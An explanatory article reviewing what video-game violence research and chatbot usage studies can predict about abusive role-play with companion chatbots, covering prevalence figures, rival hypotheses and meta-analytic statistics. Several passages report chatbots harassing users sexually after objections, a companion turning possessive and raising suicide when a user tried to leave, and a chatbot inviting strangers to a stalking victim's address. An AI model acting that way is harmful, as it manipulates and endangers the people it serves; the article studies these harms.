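# What media-effects research can and cannot predict about abusive role-play with chatbots

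## What is abusive role-play with a chatbot, and what do people want to predict about it?

Abusive role-play is interactive fiction in which a user and a chatbot act out violence, coercion or sexual abuse. They take turns writing the scene, with the user typing speech or action and the chatbot answering in character. The user may play the abuser, the victim or a narrator who directs both. People do this with companion or character chatbots, such as those on Replika and Character.AI, which keep up a persona for company, romance or fiction. They also do it with general assistants such as ChatGPT.

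Some researchers and campaigners fear that abusive role-play with chatbots desensitizes users to violence and lets them rehearse abuse they may later commit. Others see it as fiction like any other, or as an outlet that keeps users from abusing real people. Few studies have tested these claims on chatbots directly, so both sides draw on older research into violent video games, pornography and the idea that venting relieves anger. It is not yet clear whether those findings apply to chatbots, which respond and adapt to the user.

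### What belongs under the name

In abusive role-play, the user may play the abuser or the victim. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of character descriptions on Character.AI, found that the character was more often violent towards the user than the reverse. But *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), which drew motives from users' posts, found that some users engage in "violence play", simulating combative or abusive scenarios to feel powerful. A theory about rehearsing abuse fits a user who plays the abuser far better than one who plays the victim.

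Harassment by a chatbot is different from abusive role-play that a user asks for, though the two are often confused. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, examined 35,105 negative app-store reviews of Replika and found 800 that complained of unwanted sexual behaviour. Some of these users had wanted a friend or something like a therapist, and some said the chatbot carried on after they objected. The complaints are evidence of harm to users, but we can't tell from them whether people who ask for abusive fiction go on to harm anyone else.

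Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. They sorted the chatbot's part in harmful exchanges by how far it started them and how directly it took part, which helps distinguish abusive role-play from harassment. In abusive role-play, the user starts the scene and the chatbot takes part fully. The distinction can be less clear in practice. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people who left AI companions, had a companion whose creator had based it on a mentally ill character in a book. It grew possessive and belittling, and when she tried to end the relationship it brought up suicide. She had chosen to talk with the character but did not want its control over her. In such a case, role-play becomes harassment when the user no longer wants the scene, and a transcript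 may not show when that happens.

A chatbot can also help somebody abuse a real person, for instance by advising a stalker. Such abuse already has a victim, so the harm is clear without a theory of media effects, and framing the conversation as fiction changes little. In Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, law professor Yvonne McDermott Rees described a Massachusetts man guilty of cyberstalking who used chatbots to impersonate his victim in sexual conversations with strangers. If users asked where she lived, one of the chatbots would invite them to her home address. This put her at risk whatever the strangers thought the conversation was.

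### The claims in *Invisible No More*

McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, draw similar lines. Their report, which came out in March 2026 from a group mostly at Durham and Swansea universities, concerns violence against women and girls. It divides the chatbot's part in that violence into four types:

- **Chatbot-driven:** the chatbot starts the abuse, for example by sexually harassing its user.
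- **Chatbot-enabled:** the chatbot helps a user to abuse someone, for example with advice on stalking.
- **Chatbot-simulated:** the user begins an abusive role-play and the chatbot co-produces it.
- **Chatbot-normalising:** the chatbot excuses or endorses abuse, for example by agreeing with a misogynistic remark.

The types overlap. A companion that sends an unprompted invitation to role-play may fall under both "driven" and "simulated". Abusive role-play is also somewhat wider than the simulated type, since it includes violence unrelated to the victim's sex. The paper that defines these types uses "simulated" rather than "role-play" because "play" suggests harmless fun.

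They make three claims about simulation, namely that it can desensitise users, that it lets them rehearse abuse against women and girls, and that it normalises such abuse in society. They add that the immersive, personal form of the exchange "may be more likely to blur boundaries" between fantasy and everyday life. They sometimes write of normalisation as a present fact, but mostly they describe risks, using "can", "potentially" and "may". Durham University's summary likewise describes the role-plays as "risking the normalisation and legitimisation" of abuse. Where they set out these claims, they cite no study that measured users before and after role-play. The closest support they offer is an analogy with virtual-reality pornography, for which they cite McGlynn's own book on extreme pornography.

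McGlynn and colleagues also classify the simulation itself as a form of violence against women. Experiments can't settle how to use a word, but the definition they use makes the classification depend on evidence. It comes from the Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention, which covers acts of gender-based violence that result in, or are likely to result in, harm or suffering to women. Under that wording, a private role-play seems to qualify only if it makes such harm likely, which is disputed. McGlynn and colleagues describe the harm of simulation as broader and more societal than an injury to one identifiable person. If they are right, a study of individual users alone could miss part of it.

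Lawmakers were among the audience for a report on AI chatbots and violence against women, launched at the House of Lords (McGlynn, 2026, *New Report on AI Chatbots and Violence Against Women*). The report calls for an urgent review of the criminal law on simulated rape, incest and child sexual abuse.

The evidence is thin, as the review itself acknowledges. Its search returned 2,345 hits, and it found twelve academic studies on chatbots and violence against women, plus four policy reports. Six of the twelve concerned Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. The review counts only five as peer-reviewed, but it excludes conference papers from that count, and the leading computing conferences do peer-review what they publish. The studies it describes mostly record what chatbots produced or what users experienced, and none followed users to see whether their behaviour towards other people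 changed.

Two choices in the search bear on the question of effects. The search excluded studies of people who abuse chatbots as related but outside the study's scope, although a user who plays the abuser comes close to abusing the chatbot. Every search also paired a term for violence or harm with a term for chatbots or similar assistants, which left out decades of research on other media. McGlynn and colleagues attribute the gap to "epistemic invisibility", a failure to recognise these harms as harms. That may be right about research priorities, but the measurements are still missing.

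### Five rival predictions

The claims and the usual replies to them can all take the form of hypotheses that a study could contradict.

| Hypothesis | What should follow if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and rehearsal | Users who play the abuser become readier to act that way with people, more so with repetition and in situations that resemble the scene | People who play abusers by random assignment behave afterwards like people who got other fiction |
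| Desensitisation | Users in any role react less to real violence: less distress, weaker bodily arousal, slower help for a victim | Reactions fade towards the fiction but not towards real victims |
| Changed norms | Users come to see abuse as more common or more acceptable, and non-users may follow if the practice spreads | Beliefs stay where they were as use grows |
| Relief or substitution | The urge fades after a session, or real acts become rarer even though the urge remains | Urges hold steady or grow, and real acts do not fall when people gain access |
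| No effect beyond selection | Users differ from non-users before they start, and the gap does not widen | Random assignment to role-play produces a lasting change |

Relief and substitution share a row because in both, the fiction is protective, but they need different tests. Relief, or catharsis, is a change in the impulse that a researcher could look for within an hour, whereas substitution is a change in acts that would show only over months or in whole populations.

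Several of these hypotheses could be true at once. A user might feel calmer after each session but find abuse more acceptable a year later. Role-play might also make a few users worse and a few better, so the average effect could be near zero even though both groups changed.

The General Aggression Model, which Anderson and Bushman (2002) proposed in *Human Aggression* to unite several older theories, covers both rehearsal and desensitisation. The model describes one social encounter at a time. The person's traits and the situation together shape current thoughts, feelings and bodily arousal, which lead to a quick, automatic judgement of what is going on. Someone with the time and a reason to think again may revise that judgement; otherwise they act on it. The judgement draws on "knowledge structures" that develop through experience. These include scripts, which are well-practised sequences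 of how people behave in a given situation, and in which a person takes a role. Each rehearsal strengthens the links inside a script and adds links to other ideas, so the script comes to mind more easily and in more settings. Anderson and Bushman hold that even a few rehearsals can change expectations and intentions. They also hold that, over years, violent media build aggressive scripts and beliefs, dull emotional reactions and so change personality.

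This model seems to suit abusive role-play because the user takes a part and writes its lines, while a television viewer only watches. But the user is also practising a script for fiction with a machine, and the model has no rule for how far people carry a script beyond the setting in which they learned it.

The main objection comes from Ferguson and Dyck (2012), who argued in *Paradigm Change in Aggression Research* that psychologists should retire the model because the data for it had never been conclusive, newer evidence was going against it, and it rested on problematic and sometimes hidden assumptions. They saw more promise in diathesis-stress approaches, which explain aggression as the result of stress acting on an existing vulnerability. If they are right, a prediction about role-play should begin with the user's history and present troubles. *Viewpoints and Flashpoints in the Study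 of Video Game Violence and Aggression* makes the related criticism that the model implicitly treats children as passive receptacles for information. This seems a little unfair to the 2002 version, in which people's knowledge structures also steer them towards some situations and away from others. But a model that allows for this also implies that aggressive people will seek out aggressive material whether or not it changes them, so a correlation between aggression and the use of such material does not by itself support the model.

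### Which outcome?

The question of whether abusive role-play makes people violent covers at least five outcomes: aggressive thoughts, attitudes, minor aggression, partner abuse and serious crime. Anderson and Bushman define aggression as behaviour that a person intends to harm someone else, believing that it will and that the target wants to avoid it. Violence is aggression intended to cause extreme harm. A child who pushes another off a tricycle is aggressive but not violent. By this definition, a role-play is not itself aggression unless the user believes that the chatbot can suffer and wants not to. The predictions are about how the role-play affects what the user later thinks and does.

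Thoughts are the easiest outcome to shift and the least informative. Pictures of weapons are enough to bring aggressive thoughts to mind, and the effect may be short-lived. Attitudes last longer. Anderson and Bushman cite evidence that men with more favourable attitudes to violence against women are also more sexually aggressive towards women, but this is an association, and changing the attitude might not change the behaviour. Researchers can observe minor aggression in the laboratory, for example by measuring how loud a blast of noise a volunteer chooses for a stranger. Partner abuse happens mostly in private and includes control and intimidation as well as physical violence, so researchers depend heavily on what people are willing to report. Serious crime leaves better records, but it is rare, so a study would need very many users to detect any change.

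Evidence for one of these outcomes is not necessarily evidence for another. Anderson and Bushman point out that most people do not commit extreme violence, even when they could probably get away with it, because they hold themselves to moral standards. Anyone who predicts that role-play will lead to crime has to explain why those standards would not prevent it.

The target of the aggression also matters. Anderson and Bushman report that men prone to aggression against women are not generally aggressive towards everyone, and single out women who have provoked them. A test of general aggression could therefore find no effect even if treatment of a partner got worse. Hernandez-Pena, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Future Directions in Aggression Research*, want the field to move from static assessments of individuals to measuring aggression in real time and in more natural settings. That would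 be a real improvement for research on partner abuse, though it would be hard to achieve.

### Reading the numbers

People have at various times claimed that the effect of media violence on aggression is comparable to that of smoking on lung cancer, according to Psychiatric Times' *New Evidence Suggests Media Violence Effects May Be Minimal*. Judging such a claim requires a few statistical terms, which the invented figures below illustrate.

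The correlation r measures how closely two things go together. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line association. If weekly hours of abusive role-play and scores on a hostility questionnaire correlated at r = 0.10, the hours would account for 1 per cent of the variation in scores (0.10 squared).

The other common measure, d, is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individuals from their group's average. If role-players average 52 on the questionnaire and other people average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.2. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen role-player would outscore a randomly chosen other person about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups were the same. When the groups are of equal size, a small d is about twice the corresponding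 r, so a d of 0.2 and an r of 0.10 describe associations of about the same strength.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain such an estimate is. The usual 95 per cent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. With 85 people in each group, an estimate of d = 0.2 would have an interval from about -0.1 to 0.5, which is consistent with a slight benefit, no effect or a moderate harm.

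A meta-analysis pools many studies of one question and gives the more precise ones more weight. Ten studies of that size, all measuring the same effect and averaging d = 0.2, would narrow the interval to roughly 0.1 to 0.3. But pooling reduces only random error. If all ten studies use the same poor measure of aggression, the pooled estimate has the same flaw, and the narrower interval makes it look more certain.

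None of this establishes cause. Hostile people may choose violent characters (a selection effect), or months with violent characters may make calm people hostile (a socialisation effect), and a survey could produce r = 0.10 in either case. Random assignment removes selection, because chance decides who plays what. Where researchers cannot assign people, they can measure hostility before anyone starts and see whether role-play predicts a later change. That is better than a single survey, but something unmeasured, such as a relationship breaking down in the meantime, could still cause both the role-play and the hostility.

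## How common is it, who does it, and which part do they play?

No study seems to have measured what share of chatbot users take part in abusive role-play. Researchers have instead counted violent characters, violent messages that children typed, and harmful passages in chats that users chose to post. AI companies have classified samples of their own traffic. The figures range from under 0.1 per cent to more than a third, mostly because they are percentages of different things.

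### Violent characters on offer

Character.AI lets users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, researchers collected 5.76 million character descriptions between April and August 2025 and coded 2,468 of them, all in English. They judged 22 per cent of the 1,468 most popular characters to be violent or abusive, compared with 12 per cent of 1,000 characters chosen at random.

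The popular sample is the better guide to what people play, because its median character had exchanged about 29 million messages with users, compared with 796 for the median character in the random sample. Violent characters made up 22 per cent of the popular sample and 12 per cent of the random one, which suggests that they attract more than their share of use. But these percentages count characters, so they don't show what share of users or messages involved violent ones. The coding was also broad enough that a job in organised crime could make a character count as violent. The researchers saw no conversations, so they could not tell whether users took up the violence in a character's description, ignored it, or brought violence to a character written as gentle.

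*Character Flaws*, a report by the network-mapping company Graphika, used keyword searches to count characters with more extreme themes on five character platforms at the end of January 2025. It found over 10,000 characters that presented as sexualised minors, nearly all on one site, and no more than 50 hateful or violent-extremist characters on any platform. A keyword search misses characters whose creators avoid the keywords. The number of characters is also a poor guide to use, since those reproduced in the report had between about 20,000 and 4.5 million chats each.

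### What children type, and what users post

The most direct evidence of use concerns children and comes from Aura, which sells child-safety software, including a monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records what a child types. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues analysed keystrokes from 3,363 young people who had used at least one AI app between January and September 2025. They counted in "app-days". One app-day is everything one child typed into one app on one day. Violence appeared on 15 per cent of the 42,355 app-days, and 21 per cent of the children had at least one such day.

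Aura (2025) had earlier published a higher figure, apparently from the same data. It reported that 37 per cent of children's companionship interactions with AI involved violence. VICE's *Kids Are Bonding With AI Companions, and Things Are Getting Violent* misreported this as 37 per cent of the children who use AI for companionship. Aura's figure is consistent with the journal article but has a smaller base, because it covers only companionship interactions. The company puts these at 42 per cent of children's AI use, and 37 per cent of 42 per cent is about 15.5 per cent.

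Neither figure measures how common abusive role-play is. The code covers any message that describes, communicates or inflicts violence, even a slap, and one such message marks the whole day as violent. A superhero fight would count, as would a scene in which the child fends off an attacker. The keyboard did not capture the chatbot's replies, and the coders did not record who was hurting whom. Aura reports that half of the violent material occurred alongside sexual role-play. Maheux and colleagues caution that the two may come from separate exchanges on the same day, though they also say they saw a good deal of explicitly violent sexual role-play while coding. They give no rate for this violent sexual role-play, which is the closest their data come to abusive role-play.

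They also found that children typed the most words on days with violence, which they interpret as a sign of greater engagement. Some of this may be an artefact. If one violent message is enough to count a day as violent, days when a child types more are more likely to be counted.

Maheux and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because these children had watchful parents and could switch the keyboard off. That is plausible, but some parents may buy monitoring software because they are already worried about a child, which would push the figures up. Six of the nine researchers work for Aura, which stands to gain from parents' alarm. The article was peer reviewed and defines its terms, so readers can see what the 15 per cent includes.

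Conversations that users post online show both sides of the exchange. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, extracted the text of over 30,000 chats from screenshots posted on Reddit forums about AI companions in 2022 and 2023. An automated moderation tool gave about 27 per cent of the chats a high score for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm. That figure includes sexual scenes without coercion. People also post what is funny or shocking, so the sample over-represents extremes, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. It can show that abusive exchanges occur and what they look like, but not how often they happen in private.

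Chu and colleagues also conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their own counts only weakly support this. On the first turn, 662 users and 623 chatbots crossed the threshold for violence, and on the second turn, 395 users and 597 chatbots did. The median excerpt was five turns long, and a screenshot leaves out whatever came before it, so the violence may have begun before the first visible turn.

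### General assistants and the adult population

Role-play of any kind is a small share of use on general assistants. Games and role-play account for 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still about 10 million, though most presumably have nothing to do with abuse.

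Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that romantic or sexual role-play made up under 0.1 per cent of about 4.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. This figure is close to a minimum because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage such role-play, and its analysts first removed conversations about writing stories or fictional dialogue, which probably included some abusive fiction. They warn that usage may be very different on platforms built for role-play.

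One such difference appears in the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and hobbyists access to many different models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark, 2026) analysed over 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that role-play made up 52 per cent of the use of open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Those models handled about 30 per cent of all tokens, so their role-play alone would be roughly a sixth of the total. Counting tokens probably inflates the share, because role-plays run long and an application usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message. The category also includes ordinary games and creative dialogue. Still, anyone who looked only at ChatGPT and Claude would miss much of the role-play.

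Surveys of adults can cover users of any chatbot, but so far they have asked about related uses rather than abusive role-play itself. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that 4 per cent of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever use chatbots for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 9 per cent of whom said they had ever used it for sexual chat or role-play. Neither survey separates abusive scenes from affectionate ones, and people may not admit to the abusive kind.

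Much less is known about who the users are. In the Aura data, violence appeared on 15 to 24 per cent of app-days among children under 12 and on 6 to 8 per cent at ages 16 and 17. But the younger group contained only about 430 children, and parents may monitor a ten-year-old for different reasons than a sixteen-year-old. The evidence on sex conflicts, and it comes from two studies in which nobody asked users their gender. Chu and colleagues infer that members of companion forums tend to be young and male, based on the other forums they visit. But on Character.AI, 87 per cent of the popular characters with a stated gender included a man, often as the user's boyfriend, husband or crush, so the audience there may be partly female.

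### Why the part matters

A survey of "violent chatbot use" would group people who write the abuser's lines with people who write the victim's, even though the hypotheses about harm predict different outcomes for each.

To test the rehearsal hypothesis in users who enjoy dominating a character, researchers would need to measure whether those users control their partners or are violent towards them. Selection is hardest to rule out in this group, because a wish to dominate people could lead to both the role-play and the behaviour towards partners.

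If role-play affects users who play the victim, it might lead them to see jealousy and control as signs of love. Researchers would then need to measure whether these users tolerate more of both from a real partner. A test of the users' own aggression could show no effect even if that tolerance had grown.

Readers of dark romance, a genre in which the love interest is dangerous or cruel, overlap with this group but may want the plot. Some descriptions on Character.AI present the character's hostility as an obstacle the user must overcome to start a relationship, as a novel in the genre might. It makes sense to compare such users with people who read the same story in a book. If the two groups end up with the same beliefs about relationships, the chatbot has had no effect on those beliefs beyond that of the story itself.

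For survivors who rework an experience, the outcomes of interest are different again, namely distress, sleep and avoidance. The same scene might improve or worsen these depending on who controls it. One Reddit user in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* described replaying situations that had set off mental health episodes, in a setting where nobody could get hurt, and credited this with helping their recovery. The post does not say that the situations involved abuse, and one person's account can't show that the method works. Another user found a chatbot's coercive turn distressing enough to post a warning with the screenshot.

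Some young users only want to see what the chatbot will do. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes boundary-testing as one of three kinds of play, alongside creative and emotionally grounded play. A fourteen-year-old who attacks a character to provoke a silly reply may have no interest in the violence.

Mixing users who play the abuser with those who don't can hide an effect even in a large study. Suppose one user in five plays the abuser, and role-play raises aggression by d = 0.2 in that fifth but has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.04. A simple two-group experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and about 9,800 per group to detect 0.04. A null result from a few hundred mixed users would therefore be almost no evidence about those who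 play abusers.

### How common are coercive fantasies?

Many violent characters threaten the user, but many people have such fantasies without any chatbot. *Women's Erotic Rape Fantasies* (Critelli and Bivona, 2008) reviewed surveys in which between 31 and 57 per cent of women reported fantasies of being forced into sex. For 9 to 17 per cent, it was a frequent or favourite fantasy. The share who report one depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *The Nature of Women's Rape Fantasies* (2009), a survey of 355 women at a university by the same researchers, 52 per cent reported a fantasy of being overpowered or forced by a man, but only 32 per cent did when the question used the word "rape".

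Men have these fantasies too. Joyal, Cossette and Lapierre (2015), in *What Exactly Is an Unusual Sexual Fantasy?*, surveyed about 1,500 adults online, most of them in Quebec. About 29 per cent of the women and 31 per cent of the men had fantasised about being forced to have sex. Fewer had fantasised about forcing someone else, about 11 per cent of the women and 22 per cent of the men. Fantasies of submission and domination tended to occur in the same people, so those who play victims and those who play abusers may not be separate groups. The participants were volunteers, and people uncomfortable answering questions about sex probably stayed away.

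People can fantasize about an event without wanting it to happen. Many of the women who described strong submission fantasies to Joyal and colleagues added that they never wanted them to come true. Critelli and Bivona similarly point out that a woman who imagines being overpowered controls the scene, unlike a real victim. This reasoning applies much better to fantasies of being forced than to fantasies of forcing someone, where the person imagining the scene would also be in control in real life. Whether fantasies of forcing someone predict conduct is a separate and harder question. But fantasies of being forced are common enough that the popularity of menacing characters does not, on its own, suggest that their users are unusual.

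### What a usage log would need

To support predictions, chat logs would have to include both sides of the conversation and follow the same users over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) offers a partial model, using 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also gave their age and gender. Similar donations from users of character platforms would be far more informative than another collection of screenshots, although people might withhold the chats that matter most.

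The log would need to record the user's role turn by turn, since people switch parts or step out to narrate. Researchers rarely do this. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, analysed 248,830 Reddit posts and identified ten roles, such as soulmate and coach, but only for the chatbot. The log would also need finer categories of theme than "violence", to separate a sword fight from the control of a partner or a sexual assault.

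Dose means how often and for how long someone plays abusive scenes, which a yes-or-no measure does not record. The typical child in the Aura data used AI apps on four days, and the heaviest user on 247. Escalation is a rise in severity over weeks or months. If users ask for harsher scenes each time, their reactions to the fiction may be fading, but if the chatbot makes the scenes harsher, the cause may lie in the product.

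Age may be the hardest of these to measure accurately. Maheux and colleagues relied on the birth years that parents entered, and their data list eight users as one year old.

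## How large is the measured link between violent video games and aggression?

Researchers do not yet have logs of that kind, so forecasts about abusive role-play rely on older research, especially on violent video games. The main meta-analyses found correlations between violent games and aggression of about 0.06 to 0.2. The lower figures are the better guide to cause because they come mostly from studies that followed young people over time and controlled for how aggressive they were at the start. Researchers on both sides of the debate now get fairly similar numbers, and they disagree mainly about whether a correlation of 0.06 or 0.08 is meaningful.

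### Four meta-analyses

The highest estimate comes from *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010). Craig Anderson, co-creator of the General Aggression Model, and his colleagues pooled experiments, one-off surveys and longitudinal studies, which measure the same people at least twice. Playing violent games was associated with more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, more bodily arousal, less empathy and less helping, with correlations of around 0.2. They concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression and reported little sign of publication bias. *Much Ado About Nothing*, a comment in the same journal, countered that several recent meta-analyses had found little effect when they focused on the outcomes closest to serious aggression.

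In 2015, Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and persistent critic of such claims, found a much lower correlation between violent games and aggression, about 0.06. His meta-analysis covered 101 published and unpublished studies of children, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Researchers Delve Into Data on Video Games and Aggression in Kids*, though these also dealt with depression, attention and school performance.

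Anderson's and Ferguson's estimates differ partly because of statistical controls. Ferguson used partial effect sizes, which measure the association that remains after adjusting for other variables. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015), a commentary in the same issue, called this choice unjustified on methodological and theoretical grounds. Controls can remove too much. If violent games make a child hostile and the hostility leads to fights, adjusting for hostility removes part of the games' effect. But not controlling for earlier aggression is worse, because the estimate then includes selection effects.

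Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, avoided some of this by pooling only longitudinal studies, and only those that measured overt physical aggression. Prescott and colleagues found 24 such studies with over 17,000 participants. The average ages ran from 9 to 19, and the gaps between measurements from three months to four years. Violent play predicted later aggression at 0.11 after allowing for aggression at the start, and at 0.08 after allowing for other variables as well. (These are standardised regression coefficients, which read much like r but hold the other variables constant.)

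The effect looked largest among white participants, smaller among Asian participants and not statistically significant among Hispanic participants. The groups may not really differ, because the difference between them was significant only under a model that assumes one true effect for all studies, not under one that lets the effect vary between studies. In Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?*, Hull speculated that American individualism might explain the pattern.

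Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, examined much the same question as Prescott and colleagues, using more studies. They preregistered their analysis, filing the plan publicly before carrying it out. Across 28 samples and about 21,000 young people, they found a correlation of 0.059 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084). They say that Prescott's team missed several studies and used some figures larger than those in the original papers, but acknowledge that the team may have asked the original researchers for special analyses.

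| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues (2010) | Experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies of children and adults | Aggressive behaviour, including mild laboratory acts | About 0.2 |
| Ferguson (2015) | 101 studies of children, not all on aggression | Aggressive behaviour | About 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues (2018) | 24 longitudinal studies, over 17,000 young people | Physical aggression | 0.11, or 0.08 with further controls |
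| Drummond and colleagues (2020) | 28 longitudinal samples, about 21,000 young people | Aggressive or violent behaviour | 0.06 |

The confidence interval from Drummond and colleagues includes the 0.08 that Prescott and colleagues found with further controls, so the two teams measured a link of nearly the same size but drew opposite conclusions. The 2010 figure differs because it also includes experiments, which typically test people minutes after a short session, and surveys, which cannot show whether violent games make people aggressive or aggressive people choose violent games.

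No large meta-analysis of violent games seems to have appeared since 2020. Borrego-Ruiz and Borrego (2025), in *Adolescent Aggression*, reviewed the literature without pooling the results. *Relationship of Digital Game Addiction with Aggression and Anger* pools recent studies, but they concern compulsive gaming rather than violent content.

### Correcting for unpublished studies

Journals have tended to prefer positive findings, which distorts averages of published results, especially when the studies are small. A correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant in a study of 50 people, but only about 0.06 in a study of 1,000. If the true correlation is 0.06 and journals print only significant results, every published positive correlation from a study of 50 people will be more than four times the true value.

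Analysts look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true value, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, the plot is lopsided. One correction, trim-and-fill, adds mirror images of the most extreme studies to restore the balance and then recalculates the average. Regression methods draw a line through the plot to estimate the result of a study with no sampling error.

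Another method, p-curve, uses only the significant results, those with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. Significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is no effect, but more of them fall near zero if there is one. The analyst estimates the effect size by finding the one that best fits this distribution. A cluster of p-values just under 0.05 suggests that researchers tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

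All of these corrections are educated guesses about unpublished studies. A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than publication bias, for instance because the small studies used games that were more violent, and p-curve can give a wrong estimate when the true effect varies from study to study.

Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, applied such corrections to the 2010 data. Hilgard describes the results on the blog Crystal Prison Zone. For experiments on aggressive behaviour, the uncorrected correlation was 0.21. Trim-and-fill lowered it to 0.18 and p-curve to 0.08. Hilgard and colleagues concluded that the true correlation was at most 0.15 and possibly as low as 0.02.

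They also found that Anderson and colleagues had discarded nearly all the nonsignificant results by restricting the data to the experiments they rated as better. The larger effects that the 2010 paper reported for those experiments may therefore come from selection rather than better methods.

The correction greatly changes how many participants an experiment needs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test, an experiment needs about 140 participants if the uncorrected figure is right, but 960 if the p-curve estimate is. Four out of five of the experiments that Anderson and colleagues rated best had fewer than 140. An experiment on abusive role-play with similar sample sizes would probably miss an effect of 0.08, and any significant result would overstate the effect's size.

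Kepes, Bushman and Anderson (2017) replied with their own corrections in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. By Hilgard's account, they removed outliers, averaged the five most precise studies and fitted a selection model, which assumes a particular probability that a null result is published. They acknowledged that selective publishing seemed to have harmed knowledge of the subject, but many of their corrected estimates stayed close to the original, so they judged that the true effects were only modestly overstated. Hilgard thinks these corrections are too weak, because trim-and-fill tends to leave much of the bias in place and the selection model used probabilities fixed in advance instead of estimating them from the data. He admits to knowing less about the selection model and calls his objection to it a guess.

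Both sides accept that there is some bias in the experiments, and the estimated effect depends on the choice of correction. The longitudinal studies show less evidence of bias. Drummond and colleagues ran several tests on their 28 samples and found no publication bias, and their correction moved the estimate only from 0.059 to 0.060. Hilgard did not challenge the longitudinal research, and finds an effect of hundreds of hours of play over a year more plausible than an effect of one 15-minute session.

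### How far apart are the two sides?

In 2019 Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard University argued that the rival meta-analyses disagreed less than their conclusions suggested. They analysed three of them, from 2010, 2015 and 2018, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*. For each one, they first reproduced the main result as closely as they could, then repeated the analysis with only the studies that were longitudinal or controlled for earlier aggression.

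Each of the six analyses estimated the share of true effects above a chosen threshold. True effects can differ between studies because the games, players and measures differ. The analyst estimates the average of these effects, μ, and their standard deviation, τ, after removing variation due to chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the share above a threshold q is Φ((μ − q)/τ), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

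Suppose that μ is 0.14 and τ is 0.05. For a threshold of 0.10, the value in brackets is 0.8, and about 79 per cent of the true effects are above the threshold. For a threshold of 0.20, the value is -1.2 and the share is about 12 per cent. Nearly all the true effects are above zero.

This invented example is close to a real one. When Mathur and VanderWeele corrected the 2010 data for publication bias, the average effect was 0.14, and they estimated that 100 per cent of effects were above zero, 76 per cent above 0.10 and 10 per cent above 0.20. Their result is more favorable to the 2010 paper than Hilgard's correction, partly because it covers all the studies, not just the experiments. Across the six analyses, most effects were above zero and few were above 0.20.

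The method narrows the numerical dispute because it doesn't depend on whether an average is statistically significant. One meta-analysis may report an average effect of 0.06 with an interval that just includes zero, and another an average of 0.08 with an interval that just excludes it. Press releases would then announce opposite findings, although the underlying effects could be almost identical. Mathur and VanderWeele saw "considerable consensus" on small but consistent harmful effects.

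But the calculation mostly uses the studies' results as reported, so a flaw that most of them share would shift the whole distribution. Mathur and VanderWeele acknowledge that they have not settled the arguments about method, and that researchers have not agreed how large an effect must be to matter in the real world.

*Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, a critique of their paper, argues that the three meta-analyses are not equally rigorous and that a tiny effect is not necessarily a true one. It compares the game effects with the statistically significant but nonsensical effects found in studies of extrasensory perception, and concludes that the game effects are small enough to dismiss. The comparison is a fair warning that a literature can yield an average above zero when no real effect exists. It is much less persuasive as a reason to think the game effects aren't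 real, because a slight rise in aggression after months of violent play would be unsurprising, whereas extrasensory perception would contradict a good deal of physics.

### The American Psychological Association's position

In 2015 the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, passed a resolution that linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reports that journalists and policymakers then cited the resolution as evidence that games cause mass shootings. In response, the APA revised it in 2020 to state that there is "insufficient scientific evidence" of a causal link between violent games and violent behaviour, and to warn against attributing mass shootings to games.

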